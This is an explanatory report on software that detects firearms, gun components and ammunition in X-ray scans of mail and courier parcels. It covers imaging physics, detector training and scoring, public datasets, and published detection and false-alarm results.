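# Automated detection of firearms and firearm components in X-ray scans of parcels: reliability, false alarms and human oversight

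## How parcels are X-rayed and what the software is asked to find

Automated firearm detection software searches X-ray scans of mail and courier parcels for guns, gun parts and ammunition. It is a type of automated prohibited items detection system (APIDS), software that marks suspected weapons, explosives or other banned goods in X-ray images. When the software marks something, it raises an alarm, and a human reviewer looks at the image and decides whether to have the parcel opened.

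Customs services, postal operators and couriers are interested in such software mainly because the number of parcels has grown faster than the number of staff who inspect them. According to the European Commission's *Goods bought online*, close to 5.9 billion low-value items (worth less than €150) entered the EU in 2025, up from about 4.6 billion the year before. US customs officers processed more than 1.36 billion low-value shipments in fiscal year 2024, almost ten times the 139 million of 2015, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Indefinite Suspension of the De Minimis Exemption for Mail Shipments* (2026), a rule that ends duty-free entry for cheap goods sent by post. The agency names firearms among the goods that traffickers try to bring in this way, apparently because they believe the volume makes interception unlikely.

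Manual checks have not kept pace with imports. EU authorities inspected 65 of every million imported items for product safety in 2025, down from 203 per million in 2022, according to a Commission study reported in Il Sole 24 Ore's *By 2025, 97 per cent of parcels in the European Union*. These figures cover goods such as toys and cosmetics and do not measure weapons searches, but they give some idea of how rarely an official handles a parcel's contents.

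### From the sender to the scanner

Parcels cross borders by courier or by post, and the two routes differ in who holds the parcel and how much customs knows about it beforehand. GAO's *International Mail Security* (2017), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog, describes how both work in the United States. A courier accepts the parcel abroad and keeps control of it until delivery. It must send customs electronic data about each air shipment before the aircraft lands, and during unloading it sets aside whatever customs has chosen to inspect. Mail passes from one national postal operator to another under the rules of the Universal Postal Union, a United Nations agency. The US Postal Service receives it at a handful of international centres, in sacks and bins that may each hold hundreds of pieces, and must then present it to customs. Customs has long received less advance information about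 mail than about courier parcels. As late as June 2026, U.S. Customs and Border Protection complained that it did not know in advance how many postal shipments to expect.

In the EU, couriers and postal operators file their data in a shared system called ICS2. The European Commission explains that, for air transport, they must file a minimum set of data before loading. Customs authorities analyse this data for risk and can demand more information, order a screening or forbid the carrier to load the parcel. After arrival, the carrier presents the goods to customs.

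A parcel may therefore pass through an X-ray machine before any customs officer has dealt with it. HSToday reports that the US Transportation Security Administration requires foreign airports and air carriers to screen cargo bound for the United States, and the purpose of this screening is to find bombs. In its guidance on the EU system, the Romanian tax and customs authority says the pre-loading check aims to detect immediate threats to aviation security (ANAF (2020)). FreightWaves' *Audit recommends enhancements for DHS air cargo security programs* describes a US trial of a scanner whose images a computer examines for signs of explosives. Aviation security screening therefore has a different purpose from a customs check.

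The customs search usually takes place at a sorting centre in the country of arrival. FOX 32 Chicago's *Inside look* found that officers at the mail facility near Chicago's O'Hare airport check every incoming parcel for radiation and then send it along an X-ray belt, where an officer decides whether to open it. The site handles more than 55 million packages a year, or about 150,000 a day. According to Financial News' *X-ray Eyes, Inspectors' Hands, Sniffer Dogs' Noses... Finding Drugs in 320,000 Packages* (2026), Incheon, South Korea's main airport, processed about 320,000 express shipments a day in July 2026, or nearly four a second on average.

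Analysts at Incheon study the manifests to pick out risky consignments. The cargo is then X-rayed, and anything with an odd structure or density goes to an inspection counter, where officers open the box and, if they still have doubts, cut into the goods. In 2024, Asia Business Daily's *Finding Hidden Drugs... 220,000 Cases Thoroughly Investigated Daily* described a reading room where about 40 people watched screens and each image passed in a few seconds. The daily load had just risen from 165,000 to 219,000 in a year, and it has grown by almost half since. Both reports are about drugs, but gun parts would go through the same X-ray machines and be checked by the same staff.

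Incheon's policy is to X-ray every express parcel. The US customs agency instead set a goal of inspecting all targeted international mail, so how much it inspects depends on how officers choose the targets. GAO found in 2025 that the agency had not clearly defined that goal.

### Why a parcel belt is not an airport checkpoint

Much of the software and data for screening parcels comes from luggage screening, although the two settings have little in common beyond the physics of X-ray imaging. For example, HiXray, one of the datasets in *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (2025), contains 45,364 scans from an international airport, labelled by the airport's security staff.

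At a passenger checkpoint, an officer can ask the owner what a dense block is, or have them take out a laptop and run the bag through again. A parcel's sender may be on another continent, and the addressee does not yet know it has arrived, so the reviewer has to rely on a label and a customs declaration, which may be vague or false. Parcels also vary more than luggage, which tends to hold similar things such as clothes, shoes and chargers. The same postal belt can carry car parts, kitchenware, toys and power tools. Reviewers also have to keep up with the moving belt. An officer at Incheon told Financial News that the hardest part of the job was balancing the search for concealed goods against the need to clear legitimate ones quickly.

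### How the image arises

An X-ray scanner has a source on one side of a tunnel and a row of detectors on the other. As the belt carries the parcel between them, the detectors record how much radiation gets through, line by line. The basic law is simple. If radiation of intensity I₀ enters a uniform material of thickness t, the intensity that comes out is

I = I₀ e^(−μt)

where μ, the attenuation coefficient, expresses how strongly the material weakens the beam. *On the impact of using X-ray energy response imagery for object detection* (2021) breaks μ down further, into the density of the material and a factor that depends on its atomic number and on the energy of the rays. For a real parcel the exponent is a sum over everything the ray meets on its way.

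In a scan at a single energy, a thick slab of plastic and a thin sheet of steel can weaken the beam equally and appear as the same grey. Dual-energy X-ray resolves much of this ambiguity by measuring the parcel at a lower and a higher energy. At the lower setting, around 80 kilovolts, the beam is weakened mainly by photoelectric absorption. *CRaFT-XDet* (2026) gives this absorption as proportional to the fourth power of the atomic number, so an iron atom (atomic number 26) absorbs about 350 times as much as a carbon atom (6). At the higher setting, around 140 kilovolts, the beam is weakened mainly by scattering, which depends mostly on density.

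As *XSeg* (2026) points out, the thickness t is the same in both measurements. The logarithm of I₀/I is therefore μ(low) × t at the low energy and μ(high) × t at the high energy, and dividing the first by the second cancels t. The resulting ratio depends only on the material, and the scanner uses it to estimate an *effective atomic number*, an average for whatever lies along the ray.

The machine then converts that number into a false colour. On the Rapiscan scanner in *Toward Automatic Threat Recognition for Airport X-ray Baggage Screening* (2019), metals appear blue, organic materials such as food, paper and most plastics appear orange, and materials in between appear green. The colour scheme is the manufacturer's own and is meant to help people read the image. Developers can train their software on the coloured picture, the two raw energy readings or the estimated atomic number. The Rapiscan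 project used the coloured picture that airport officers see.

Colour only narrows down what an object is made of. A steel gun barrel and a steel bicycle pump may appear in the same shade of blue, so they must be told apart by shape. How much of an object's shape the image shows depends on the type of scanner.

A single-view scanner makes one flat projection. It needs one source and one row of detectors, keeps up with a moving belt, and is the cheapest of the three main types. But everything along a ray lands on the same spot of the image, so objects overlap, and an object seen end-on loses its familiar outline. A multi-view scanner adds at least one more source-and-detector pair at another angle. The Rapiscan machine has two pairs, at nearly a right angle to each other. The parcel still passes once, at belt speed, but the extra hardware costs more and there are more images to read.

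Computed tomography (CT) builds a three-dimensional image from X-ray projections taken at many angles. As *Neural rendering enables dynamic tomography* (2024) explains, each projection contains only sums of attenuation along lines. With sums from enough directions, a computer can calculate the attenuation at each point of a slice, and the slices together form a volume. A reviewer can rotate this volume on the screen, and software can separate objects that would overlap in a flat image. CT machines are larger and more expensive than the other two types, have tended to be slower, and usually have a rotating ring of parts to maintain. They also produce far more data to process for each parcel.

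The gap in speed may be closing. PARSEC, an EU-funded project, combined CT with a detector that counts X-ray photons in several energy bands and with X-ray diffraction, which identifies a substance by how it scatters the beam. Both techniques are less common than CT. The project's own members demonstrated the combination on real parcel flows at a site of the Dutch postal operator PostNL, according to *Enhancing Europe's post and parcel security*, published by the EU's research news service, CORDIS. Operators can limit delays by setting the system to search only for selected threats instead of everything. CORDIS gives no error rates for the demonstration.

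### What counts as a target

Detection projects for parcels aim to find more than complete guns. *CEASEFIRE* (Mademlis, Cani and colleagues, 2024) describes a European system whose parcel tool is meant to find firearms, firearm components and ammunition in X-ray scans at customs offices. For scanning purposes, a firearm component is any part of a gun or any device that converts one, whether or not a given country controls it.

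Detecting components matters because a gun can be sent as separate parts in separate parcels, so that no single scan shows a complete gun. SEESAC, an arms-control body for South-East and East Europe, describes a shift towards this practice in *Cross-Border Firearms Trafficking Is Changing*, its report on a June 2026 meeting of border officials. An EU-funded project has also found this shift in seizures.

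Conversion devices are the clearest example of a small part with serious consequences. Also known as switches, auto sears or chips, they turn a semi-automatic firearm into a machine gun, as the US firearms bureau explained in a letter to Senator Charles Grassley (ATF (2025)). Grassley's office published another letter, in which the U.S. Postal Inspection Service, the law-enforcement arm of the US Postal Service, describes conversion devices sent by mail. In one case, a New York man pleaded guilty to possessing a machine gun after receiving a conversion device by post. In another, inspectors helped to intercept an international parcel of illegal gun parts on its way to a man in Massachusetts. They arranged a controlled delivery, in which officers let a parcel reach its addressee while they watch, and a search of his home then found six untraceable guns, silencers, homemade explosives and ammunition.

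The letter is good evidence that such parts travel by mail and that a small parcel can lead to an arsenal, but weaker evidence on scanning. The Inspection Service credits training, intelligence and its long experience with drug parcels, not image software, and it teaches staff to recognise suspicious features of a shipment. Seizure figures have to come from customs. Washington Examiner's *CBP seizes shipments of 'F*** THE ATF' suppressors and glock switches* reports that officers in Chicago seized 1,507 gun-altering devices in 2024, about 126 a month, and later found 255 conversion devices and 14 silencers in 107 shipments in a single April. The rise may reflect more smuggling or more intensive searching. In ABC7 Chicago's *Customs and Border Protection seizing illegal weapon parts trafficked into US*, a chief officer in Chicago said the agency had chosen to focus on these parcels.

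The word "replica" covers both harmless imitations and copies that fire. The officials at the SEESAC meeting were worried about working copies of handguns and rifles, made with industrial machine tools and carrying false markings or none. A toy pistol and a working copy can have much the same outline, so a detector should flag both.

The software recognises shapes and materials, but it cannot determine whether an item is illegal, because that depends on local law, the addressee's licence and the paperwork. Mademlis and colleagues note that buyers can order parts that their own country restricts from another country that does not. US federal law prohibits conversion devices outright, whereas a barrel or a magazine may be contraband in one country and an ordinary purchase in another. Laws also change. A new EU regulation on the import, export and transit of firearms and their essential components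 will replace the present rules by 2029. In the United States, Frost (2026) wrote to the Postmaster General in April to question a proposal that would let people send handguns through the Postal Service. Such a rule could make a parcel lawful without changing how it looks on a scan. An alarm shows only that something looks like a gun part. Whether an officer may then open the parcel, and whether its contents break any law, depends on the country.

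### Counting the errors

A detector gives each suspicious region a confidence score and raises an alarm if the score is above a set value, the *threshold*. The detector can be right or wrong whether or not it raises an alarm. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 parcels go through a scanner and 20 contain a target.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel with a target | 18 | 2 | 20 |
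| Parcel without a target | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Suppose 20 of 1,000 parcels contain a target, and the software flags 18 of those 20 and 49 of the other 980. The *detection rate*, also called recall, is the share of parcels with a target that the software flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of parcels without a target that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct, here 18 of 67, or about 27%. *Prevalence* is the share of all parcels that contain a target, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%.

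Detection rate, the share of targets found, is easy to confuse with precision, the share of alarms that are correct. This detector finds nine in ten targets, but nearly three in four of its alarms are false. Lowering the threshold would probably catch one of the two missed parcels but cause more false alarms, while raising it would reduce the reviewers' work but miss more parcels. A detection rate is therefore of little use without the false alarm rate at the same threshold. The detection rate also depends on whether one counts parcels or items. If a parcel holds three gun parts and the software marks one, the rate is 100% by parcel and 33% by item.

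Prevalence is the only one of these quantities that bench tests cannot measure. A rate of 2% is surely far too high for guns in ordinary mail, but there is no record of the true rate. GAO noted in 2017 that the actual rate of illegal items in inbound mail and express cargo was unknown, and that US customs did not track how many items it inspected. Seizure counts include only the targets that officers found, so they don't show how many were missed.

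## How a trained detector recognises a known firearm

Most software that searches X-ray scans for guns learns from examples. People draw a box around each gun in thousands of scans and label what is in it, and a neural network adjusts its internal numbers, or *weights*, until its own boxes resemble theirs. This method, called *supervised object detection*, works best on items that look like the examples, so its reliability depends heavily on which guns and which bags or parcels the developers scanned.

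### From labelled scans to a box on the screen

Duke University and the scanner maker Rapiscan documented the whole process for a US airport prototype in *Toward Automatic Threat Recognition for Airport X-ray Baggage Screening*. They packed bags with clothes, shoes and electronics, usually hid one threat in each, and scanned every bag in several positions. For the firearms class they used 43 assembled and 19 disassembled guns, which gave 3,480 images. Sharp objects, blunt weapons and liquids brought the total to 13,786 images. Workers then drew the tightest possible box around each threat in every image. Packing, scanning and labelling took more than 400 hours of work.

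The team used 70% of the images for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for the final test. The network began with weights from earlier training on everyday photographs. Edges and simple shapes look similar enough in photographs and X-rays that this head start greatly reduces the number of scans needed. Training then repeats one small step, in this case about 200,000 times. The network produces boxes for a scan, a *loss function* measures how far they are from the labels, and the training program changes the weights slightly to reduce that error. The loss usually combines several kinds of error. *DERA* (Michael, Alansari and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector whose loss is the sum of the error in naming the item, five times the error in the box's coordinates, and twice a penalty for poor overlap with the true box.

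After training, the weights stay fixed. The prototype's main design, Faster R-CNN, processes a new scan as follows:

1. A *convolutional neural network* (CNN) passes small filters over the image. Its early layers respond to edges and its later layers to larger shapes.
2. The detector lays reference boxes of many sizes over the image, scores each for how likely it is to contain an object of any kind, and keeps the best.
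3. A second stage gives each remaining box a class and a confidence score, for example "firearm, 0.92", and adjusts its edges.
4. Several boxes often cover the same gun. The software keeps the one with the highest confidence, deletes others that overlap it heavily, and moves on to the next object. This is *non-maximum suppression*.
5. The software discards every box whose confidence is below the threshold.
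6. The scanner's screen shows the remaining boxes as frames over the false-colour image.

Rapiscan's scanner already had software for finding explosives. The team left that software unchanged, added a better processor and graphics card, and ran the new detector alongside it.

Other designs merge some of these steps. Single-stage detectors, such as the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family, predict classes and boxes in one pass, which saves time. *Transformers* relate distant parts of the image to one another, and many transformer detectors output a final set of boxes without a separate step to remove duplicates. But Michael and colleagues found that their detector still sometimes drew two boxes on one object, or a single box around two neighbouring objects. Neither error necessarily causes a gun to be missed, because one box is enough to send the image to a reviewer.

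### How laboratories score a detector

To score a detector, researchers first decide when a box it draws counts as correct. They usually measure its overlap with the box a person drew, using *intersection over union* (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the person's box is 100 pixels wide and 60 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 60 = 4,800 pixels and together cover 7,200, so the IoU is 0.67. The detection counts as correct if the test requires an IoU of at least 0.5, but not if it requires 0.75.

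The next step is to rank all the boxes by confidence. In this invented test, the scans contain four guns and the detector produces five boxes:

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Guns found so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 4 |
| 0.90 | Yes | 2 of 2 (100%) | 2 of 4 |
| 0.70 | No | 2 of 3 (67%) | 2 of 4 |
| 0.60 | Yes | 3 of 4 (75%) | 3 of 4 |
| 0.40 | No | 3 of 5 (60%) | 3 of 4 |

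*Average precision* (AP) rewards a detector for finding many guns before it makes mistakes. Each gun counts for a quarter here, multiplied by the precision at the point where the detector finds it. The fourth gun, which it never finds, adds nothing:

AP = ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 0.75 + ¼ × 0 ≈ 0.69

Formally, AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. *Mean average precision* (mAP) is the mean AP across all classes. If the same detector had an AP of 0.91 for ammunition, its mAP over the two classes would be 0.80.

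*Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques*, a 2025 comparison by Cani and colleagues, uses two versions of the score. The first, mAP50, requires an overlap of 0.5. The second, mAP50:95, is the average over ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so loose boxes lower it. On the same set of knife and scissor scans, one detector scored 0.87 by the first measure and 0.41 by the second. It found most of the items but did not frame them tightly, which matters little if a person will look at the image.

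mAP covers every threshold, but a deployed scanner runs at only one, so a good mAP is not enough to predict how the scanner will perform. In the example above, where the AP is 0.69, the detector finds two of the four guns with no false boxes at a threshold of 0.8, and three guns with one false box at a threshold of 0.5.

Gaus, Bhowmik and Breckon (2019) of Durham University compared detectors on scans from subway stations in *On the Use of Deep Learning for the Detection of Firearms*. RetinaNet, a single-stage design, had an average precision (AP) of 0.92 for firearms, and Faster R-CNN had 0.91. When the task was only to decide whether a scan contained a gun, Faster R-CNN flagged all the scans that did and 0.36% of those that did not. RetinaNet flagged 83% and 0.18%, so it missed about one gun scan in six despite its slightly higher AP. A lower threshold might have closed much of the gap,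 but the AP would not have shown that one was needed.

The false alarm rate is even harder to infer, because measuring it requires scans without any target, and many test sets have none. *Can a Second-View Image Be a Language?* (Peng, Tao and colleagues, 2025) compares the six main X-ray datasets, and in five of them every image contains a listed item. Wrong boxes on such images lower a detector's mAP, but they do not show how often it would stop a harmless parcel.

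The scoring rules also reject some detections that would help a reviewer. In the US prototype's test, one box that covered only the head of a hammer counted as a false alarm because it overlapped too little with the box around the whole tool, though it would still have led an officer to the hammer.

### What the public datasets contain

Since each dataset has its own scanners, items and classes, a score means little without knowing which dataset it comes from. These are some of the most widely used or most relevant:

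| Dataset | Images | Contents | Firearms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDXray | 8,150 of baggage | Simple, uncluttered bags | Guns |
| SIXray | 1,059,231, of which 8,929 have a listed item | Subway bags | Guns |
| OPIXray | 8,885 | Staged airport luggage | No |
| PIDray | 47,677 | Airport, subway and railway checkpoints; some items deliberately hidden | Guns, bullets |
| HiXray | 45,364 | Airport luggage | No |
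| CLCXray | 9,565 | Subway bags, and slightly more staged ones | No |
| EDS | 14,219 | Staged packages on three scanners | No |
| DvXray | 32,000 | Two views of each scan | Yes |
| LDXray | 146,997 pairs | Two views of each scan | No |
| MMXray | 52,124 | Airports, subways and parcel sites, plus merged images | Guns, bullets |

MMXray is the only dataset known to include scans from parcel facilities. Wen, Gao and colleagues (*OneFocus*, 2026) assembled it from several kinds of site and report scores for all the sites combined, so their results do not yet show how well a detector finds guns in parcels.

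Better data exist, but access is restricted. *Towards Automatic Threat Detection* (Akcay and Breckon, 2020) describes a UK government dataset with 4,680 images of concealed firearms and 67,672 harmless images from real screening of baggage and parcels. That is enough harmless scans that researchers could measure a false alarm rate as well as a detection rate. Most teams instead train and test on public datasets, which contain scans of passengers' bags.

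### Merged images for rare items

Guns are scarce in these collections, and individual types of firearm component are even scarcer. Developers can make more examples by merging a scan of a gun or component with a scan of a harmless bag or parcel. Akcay and Breckon call this *threat image projection* and note that it is also used to train human screeners.

The merged image has to reflect how X-rays pass through overlapping objects. Attenuation adds up along a ray, so the fractions of radiation that the objects let through multiply. If a gun part lets through 20% of the beam and the contents behind it let through 50%, the overlap should let through 10%. Averaging the two images, as is common with photographs, would give 35% and make the metal look far too transparent. Wen and colleagues therefore add the logarithms of the two images and convert the sum back into brightness. Their program also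 checks that the item lies entirely inside the outline of the bag or parcel.

MMXray includes 3,000 merged images, about 6% of the dataset. A model trained without them answered 64.7% of multiple-choice questions about X-ray scans correctly, while one trained with them in both stages answered 72.8% correctly. This is a sizeable gain, but it was measured across 28 classes, not for guns in particular. Merging also gives the detector more backgrounds but no new guns or viewing angles, because each merged image reuses an existing scan of an item.

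### Second views and CT

The simplest way to use a scanner with two views is to run the same detector on both images and raise an alarm if it draws a box on either. The US prototype's team scored it this way, counting a correct box in one view as a detection in both because an officer sees both images. With the same network, AP rose from 0.947 to 0.984 for firearms and from 0.786 to 0.935 for sharp objects.

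That is a fair assumption for a parcel, because one correct alarm is enough, but the second view also adds false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless parcels in each view, and the errors in the two views are independent, it will flag 1 − 0.95², or almost 10%, of harmless parcels in at least one view. The team counted the false boxes from both views, so the improvement in AP is real, but an operator would probably need a higher threshold than with a single view.

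Other designs combine the views inside the network, so that evidence from one view can raise or lower confidence in a detection from the other. Peng and colleagues use a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text and produces text. They trained it to describe the top view, then the side view, and then to draw a conclusion from both. The training scans came from LDXray, whose classes include phones, chargers, liquids and laptops but no weapons. They did not test the approach on guns, though it may well suit them.

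With CT, a detector can search a volume instead of a flat image, using filters that move in three dimensions and bounding boxes that have depth. Running an ordinary detector on individual slices takes less computation. Both approaches need labelled CT scans, but none of the 15 public datasets that Cani and colleagues list is a CT dataset. They add that most scanners in use still produce flat images. Public evidence on firearm detection is therefore mostly about flat images, and a buyer of CT equipment has little to compare a vendor's figures with.

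### The high scores of 2019

Two studies from 2019 help explain why expectations of this technology were so high. In the first, Gaus and colleagues used staged bags, with 3,192 images of firearms and 1,204 of firearm components. Faster R-CNN reached an average precision (AP) of 0.91 for firearms and 0.88 for components. The paper's summary labels both figures mean average precision (mAP), but each covers only one class, and the mean is 0.89.

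The same paper reports an accuracy of 99.96% with no false alarms. This figure is for the easier task of deciding whether a scan contains any target at all, and it comes from the same staged set. The test portion held fewer than 900 images with a target, and the detector missed about one of them. Accuracy also depends on the proportion of scans that contain a target, which the published rates imply was about a third in the test portion. If one parcel in 1,000 contained a gun, software that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate.

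In the second study, the US airport prototype achieved a firearm AP of 0.947 from a single view, taking 0.25 seconds per scan. The team also tried a single-stage detector, which took 0.04 seconds but scored only 0.757. They chose the slower detector because a checkpoint does not need to process scans at video speed. A larger network reached 0.962 but took 0.8 seconds.

The team's 62 guns appear in 3,480 images, or about 56 images per gun. The team kept both views of each bag in the same part of the data, but they mention no such rule for the guns. The test images therefore almost certainly show guns that were also in the training images. This makes the test a reasonable measure of whether a detector recognises a known firearm in a new bag, but a much weaker measure of whether it recognises a model of gun that the developers never scanned.

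### What later comparisons found

In 2025, Cani and colleagues ran a broader test, training ten detectors on six public datasets under the same rules. Their work received EU funding through CEASEFIRE, whose parcel tool has also had a customs pilot. The table gives mAP50 for a plain CNN (YOLOv8), a transformer (Co-DETR) and a hybrid that combines YOLOv8 with a partly transformer-based network.

| Dataset | CNN | Transformer | Hybrid |
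|---|---|---|---|
| OPIXray | 0.868 | 0.928 | 0.906 |
| CLCXray | 0.733 | 0.772 | 0.740 |
| SIXray | 0.901 | 0.893 | 0.906 |
| EDS | 0.547 | 0.653 | 0.588 |
| HiXray | 0.845 | 0.857 | 0.841 |
| PIDray | 0.897 | 0.852 | 0.898 |
| Average | 0.799 | 0.826 | 0.813 |

The choice of dataset affects the score far more than the choice among these three detectors. All three score about 0.9 on SIXray, much like the Durham detectors six years earlier, but only 0.55 to 0.65 on EDS, where each test uses a scanner that was absent from training. Scores of 0.9 were therefore repeatable, but specific to particular collections of scans. Neither the number of images in a dataset nor the number of classes explained the differences.

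The transformer had the best average in the table, but the hybrid was narrowly best on the stricter mAP50:95, with 0.604 against 0.600 for the plain CNN and 0.587 for the transformer. The looser measure seems more relevant to parcel screening, because a reviewer only needs to know roughly where to look.

More surprisingly, three add-ons designed for X-ray images made YOLOv8 worse on all six datasets. Their inventors developed them for older detectors, and the team suspects they are poorly suited to the newer one.

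Only SIXray and PIDray contain guns, which were among the easiest items to detect in SIXray and the hardest in PIDray. Cani and colleagues suggest that dense metal makes an item easier to detect and a complicated shape makes it harder. Guns have both, so this could explain either result. The role of size is also unclear, because the 2025 comparison classes every item in PIDray as small, whereas Michael and colleagues, who use the same size limits, report separate scores for small, medium and large items in that dataset. An average that includes wrenches, lighters and power banks could hide a weak result for guns, so a buyer has good reason to ask for the score for guns on scans like their own.

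Speed is unlikely to determine which model to use. On one consumer graphics card, YOLOv8 took 7.5 milliseconds per image, the hybrid 12 and the transformer 187. Even the slowest could process five images a second, enough for Incheon's average express traffic at one view per parcel. Two views would double the number of images, but a busy site has many scanners and can give each its own computer.

### Detectors and vision-language models of 2026

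The detector of Michael and colleagues takes the names of the items to look for as text. It also learns the outlines of prohibited items separately and uses them to correct the early layers of the network. This X-ray-specific addition raised its mAP50:95 by 3.1 points on PIDray, to 75.2%, and by 1.6 points on CLCXray, to 65.6%. Using a standard edge filter instead barely changed the PIDray score, probably because harmless objects also have many sharp edges.

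It is less clear whether detectors are improving overall. The plain YOLOv8 in the 2025 comparison scored 80.7% on PIDray by the same measure, higher than the new detector's 75.2%. However, the two teams trained and scored their systems separately, so a gap of a few points may mean little.

On a third dataset, STCray, whose creators deliberately varied the position and orientation of the items and the clutter around them, the new detector scored only 11.7%. None of the ten detectors tested reached 13%, and the team suggests that ambiguous labels may be partly to blame. The same method can score 75% or 12% depending on the scans, so a vendor's figure means little without the name of the dataset.

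Vision-language models can answer in words, which ordinary detectors cannot. Wen and colleagues adapted a general model, Qwen2.5-VL, to X-ray scans. It chose the right type of item in 75% of multiple-choice questions and the right number of items in 61%. It had more trouble locating items, with an mAP50 of 32.2% on MMXray and 18.5% on PIDray. The detector of Michael and colleagues reached 86.2% on PIDray, but the comparison is not quite fair because that detector was trained on PIDray, while Wen and colleagues were testing how well models locate items without such training. Wen and colleagues still conclude that these models are weak at precise location and often confuse overlapping items. For now, a vision-language model looks more useful for describing a suspicious region to a reviewer than for finding it, though a description that names the wrong item a quarter of the time could mislead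 the reviewer.

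## How software looks for loose components and unfamiliar weapons

A complete gun has one of the more distinctive outlines in an X-ray scan. A loose component is harder to recognise, partly because it covers fewer pixels. Components such as barrels, magazines, frames and conversion devices also look very different from one another, and many resemble ordinary hardware. A barrel, for example, is a metal tube, and a parcel of plumbing or bicycle parts may hold several. Training examples of components are also scarce.

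A misplaced box also lowers the score more for small items than for large ones. If a detector places a box 5 pixels too far to the right, a box of 100 by 60 pixels still has an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.90 with the correct box, but a box of 20 by 20 pixels has an IoU of only 0.60. Under a strict scoring rule, the small item counts as missed, even though a reviewer would see the box in roughly the right place. A low laboratory score for components can therefore reflect misplaced boxes as well as real misses.

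Researchers have tried three main approaches: training detectors on components directly, building software that flags anything unusual, and comparing the scan with what the sender declared.

### Training on components

The most direct approach is to give components their own label and train a detector on them, as with guns. Gaus and colleagues did this in 2019 with three detectors, and each had an average precision (AP) only 0.03 lower for components than for complete firearms. This suggests that components are not much harder to detect than guns once a detector has been trained on similar ones. But the items were metal, and the team packed the bags themselves. They also do not mention keeping the components used in the test out of the training images, so the detectors may have been tested on parts they were trained on.

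Gun components seem to be harder for software to detect in parcels than in bags. In *Automated Deep Learning for Threat Detection in Luggage from X-ray Images*, Petrozziello and Jordanov trained software to decide whether a scan contained a gun barrel. They used about 1,800 two-view scans of hand luggage and about 1,800 of courier parcels, and trained a separate network on each set. At a threshold that caught 90% of the barrels, the best network raised false alarms on 6% of the harmless bags but on 37% of the harmless parcels. Unfamiliarity with parcels cannot explain the gap, because each network had trained on its own kind of scan. The researchers think the gap is probably due to the larger variety of metal items in parcels.

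Neither rate applies to a whole stream of bags or parcels. The researchers first set aside scans with little dense material, which left the more difficult ones, and the parcel test had only about 170 harmless scans. They also shrank each view to 128 by 128 pixels, so each pixel covers about 5 millimetres of a parcel 60 centimetres wide. A newer detector working at full resolution would probably do better, but the scans would still contain the same clutter of metal.

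Some parts are also more suspicious together than alone. *Falcon* (2026) presents 7,000 scans of luggage with dismantled components spread among other items, and with inert powders in place of explosives. It also presents altered copies of scans, each with one working part digitally removed. Comparing these copies with the originals can test whether software responds to a complete set of parts or just to a single suspicious shape. The mock explosives suggest that bombs are the main concern, but the same kind of test would suit a parcel that holds several gun parts.

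### Asking for an item by name

A supervised detector can find only the classes in its training data. There are often fewer than 20 of these, because X-ray machines and expert labelling are expensive (*Superpowering Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors for X-ray Vision*, 2025). Adding a new type of conversion device would normally require new scans, new bounding boxes and more training.

An *open-vocabulary* detector instead accepts the name of an item as text and searches for it, even if the item was not among its labelled classes. Such detectors exist for photographs but do poorly on X-ray images. The 2025 paper proposes RAXO, a method that adapts them without further training:

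1. The photograph detector draws boxes around possible objects in the scan.
2. For each name on the list, RAXO collects example images. It uses X-ray scans of the item if it has any.
3. If it has none, it finds photographs on the web, cuts out the item and recolours it. A language model suggests what the item is made of, and RAXO applies the matching false colour, such as blue for metal.
4. A neural network converts the examples and the boxes into lists of numbers that describe their appearance.
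5. Each box receives the name of the example it most resembles. RAXO discards boxes that look more like background or fit no class consistently.

The table shows RAXO's AP for some of the items in PIXray, a dataset of prohibited items, when RAXO had X-ray examples to work from. AP is given in per cent and averaged over strict and lenient overlap rules.

| Item | Photograph detector alone | With RAXO |
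|---|---|---|
| Gun | 31.3 | 53.6 |
| Hammer | 1.3 | 56.1 |
| Wrench | 28.2 | 52.3 |
| Screwdriver | 1.0 | 19.9 |
| Knife | 6.2 | 10.3 |
| Average of all 15 classes | 12.9 | 36.9 |

The improvement depends heavily on those X-ray examples. With web photographs alone, the average rises only from 12.9 to 16.1. On PIDray, the average is 13.4 with web photographs and 16.5 with X-ray examples, whereas ordinary supervised detectors reach 75 or more. Typing a component's name into such a system would currently add little if nobody has scanned that component.

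RAXO's performance also depends on an object's shape, and is good for distinctive shapes but poor for generic ones. On a dataset of everyday objects, *Superpowering Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors for X-ray Vision* reports that RAXO raised the AP for corkscrews from 1.0 to 90.1, but for crowbars only from 3.0 to 4.2. Many gun parts are plain tubes, plates or pins, so RAXO may well do badly on them too. The method is fast, however, adding about 3 milliseconds per scan, and a customs service could use it as a stopgap while it collects scans of a newly discovered part.

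### Flagging what is unusual

Anomaly detection software learns what ordinary parcels look like and flags whatever differs, so nobody has to list the weapons in advance. This suits the available data, because operators can gather many scans of harmless parcels but very few of guns. Researchers in this field call the approach *semi-supervised* when the training data contain only normal examples.

Griffin, in *Unexpected Item in the Bagging Area*, applied anomaly detection to whole parcels, using scans from the UK Home Office. A network trained to recognise objects in photographs produced two descriptions of each scan, one of 1,024 numbers for general appearance and one of 4,315 scores for the everyday objects it might show. A statistical model then learned how these descriptions vary among ordinary parcels and flagged parcels with very improbable descriptions as anomalies. The method caught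 90% of firearms and raised false alarms on 18% of ordinary parcels.

It did so despite identifying the contents of the scans poorly. The network's most common label was "rule", meaning a ruler, for parcels both with and without a threat. It labelled only 1.2% of the threat scans "automatic pistol". Griffin found the appearance description more useful and concluded that the method needs a network better adapted to X-ray images.

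The 18% false alarm rate is about half that of Petrozziello and Jordanov's barrel detector at the same detection rate, although Griffin's model of normal parcels included no guns. The comparison favors anomaly detection, because the barrel test excluded the easiest parcels and covered only one component. Even so, the result shows that software can find many guns without being trained on them.

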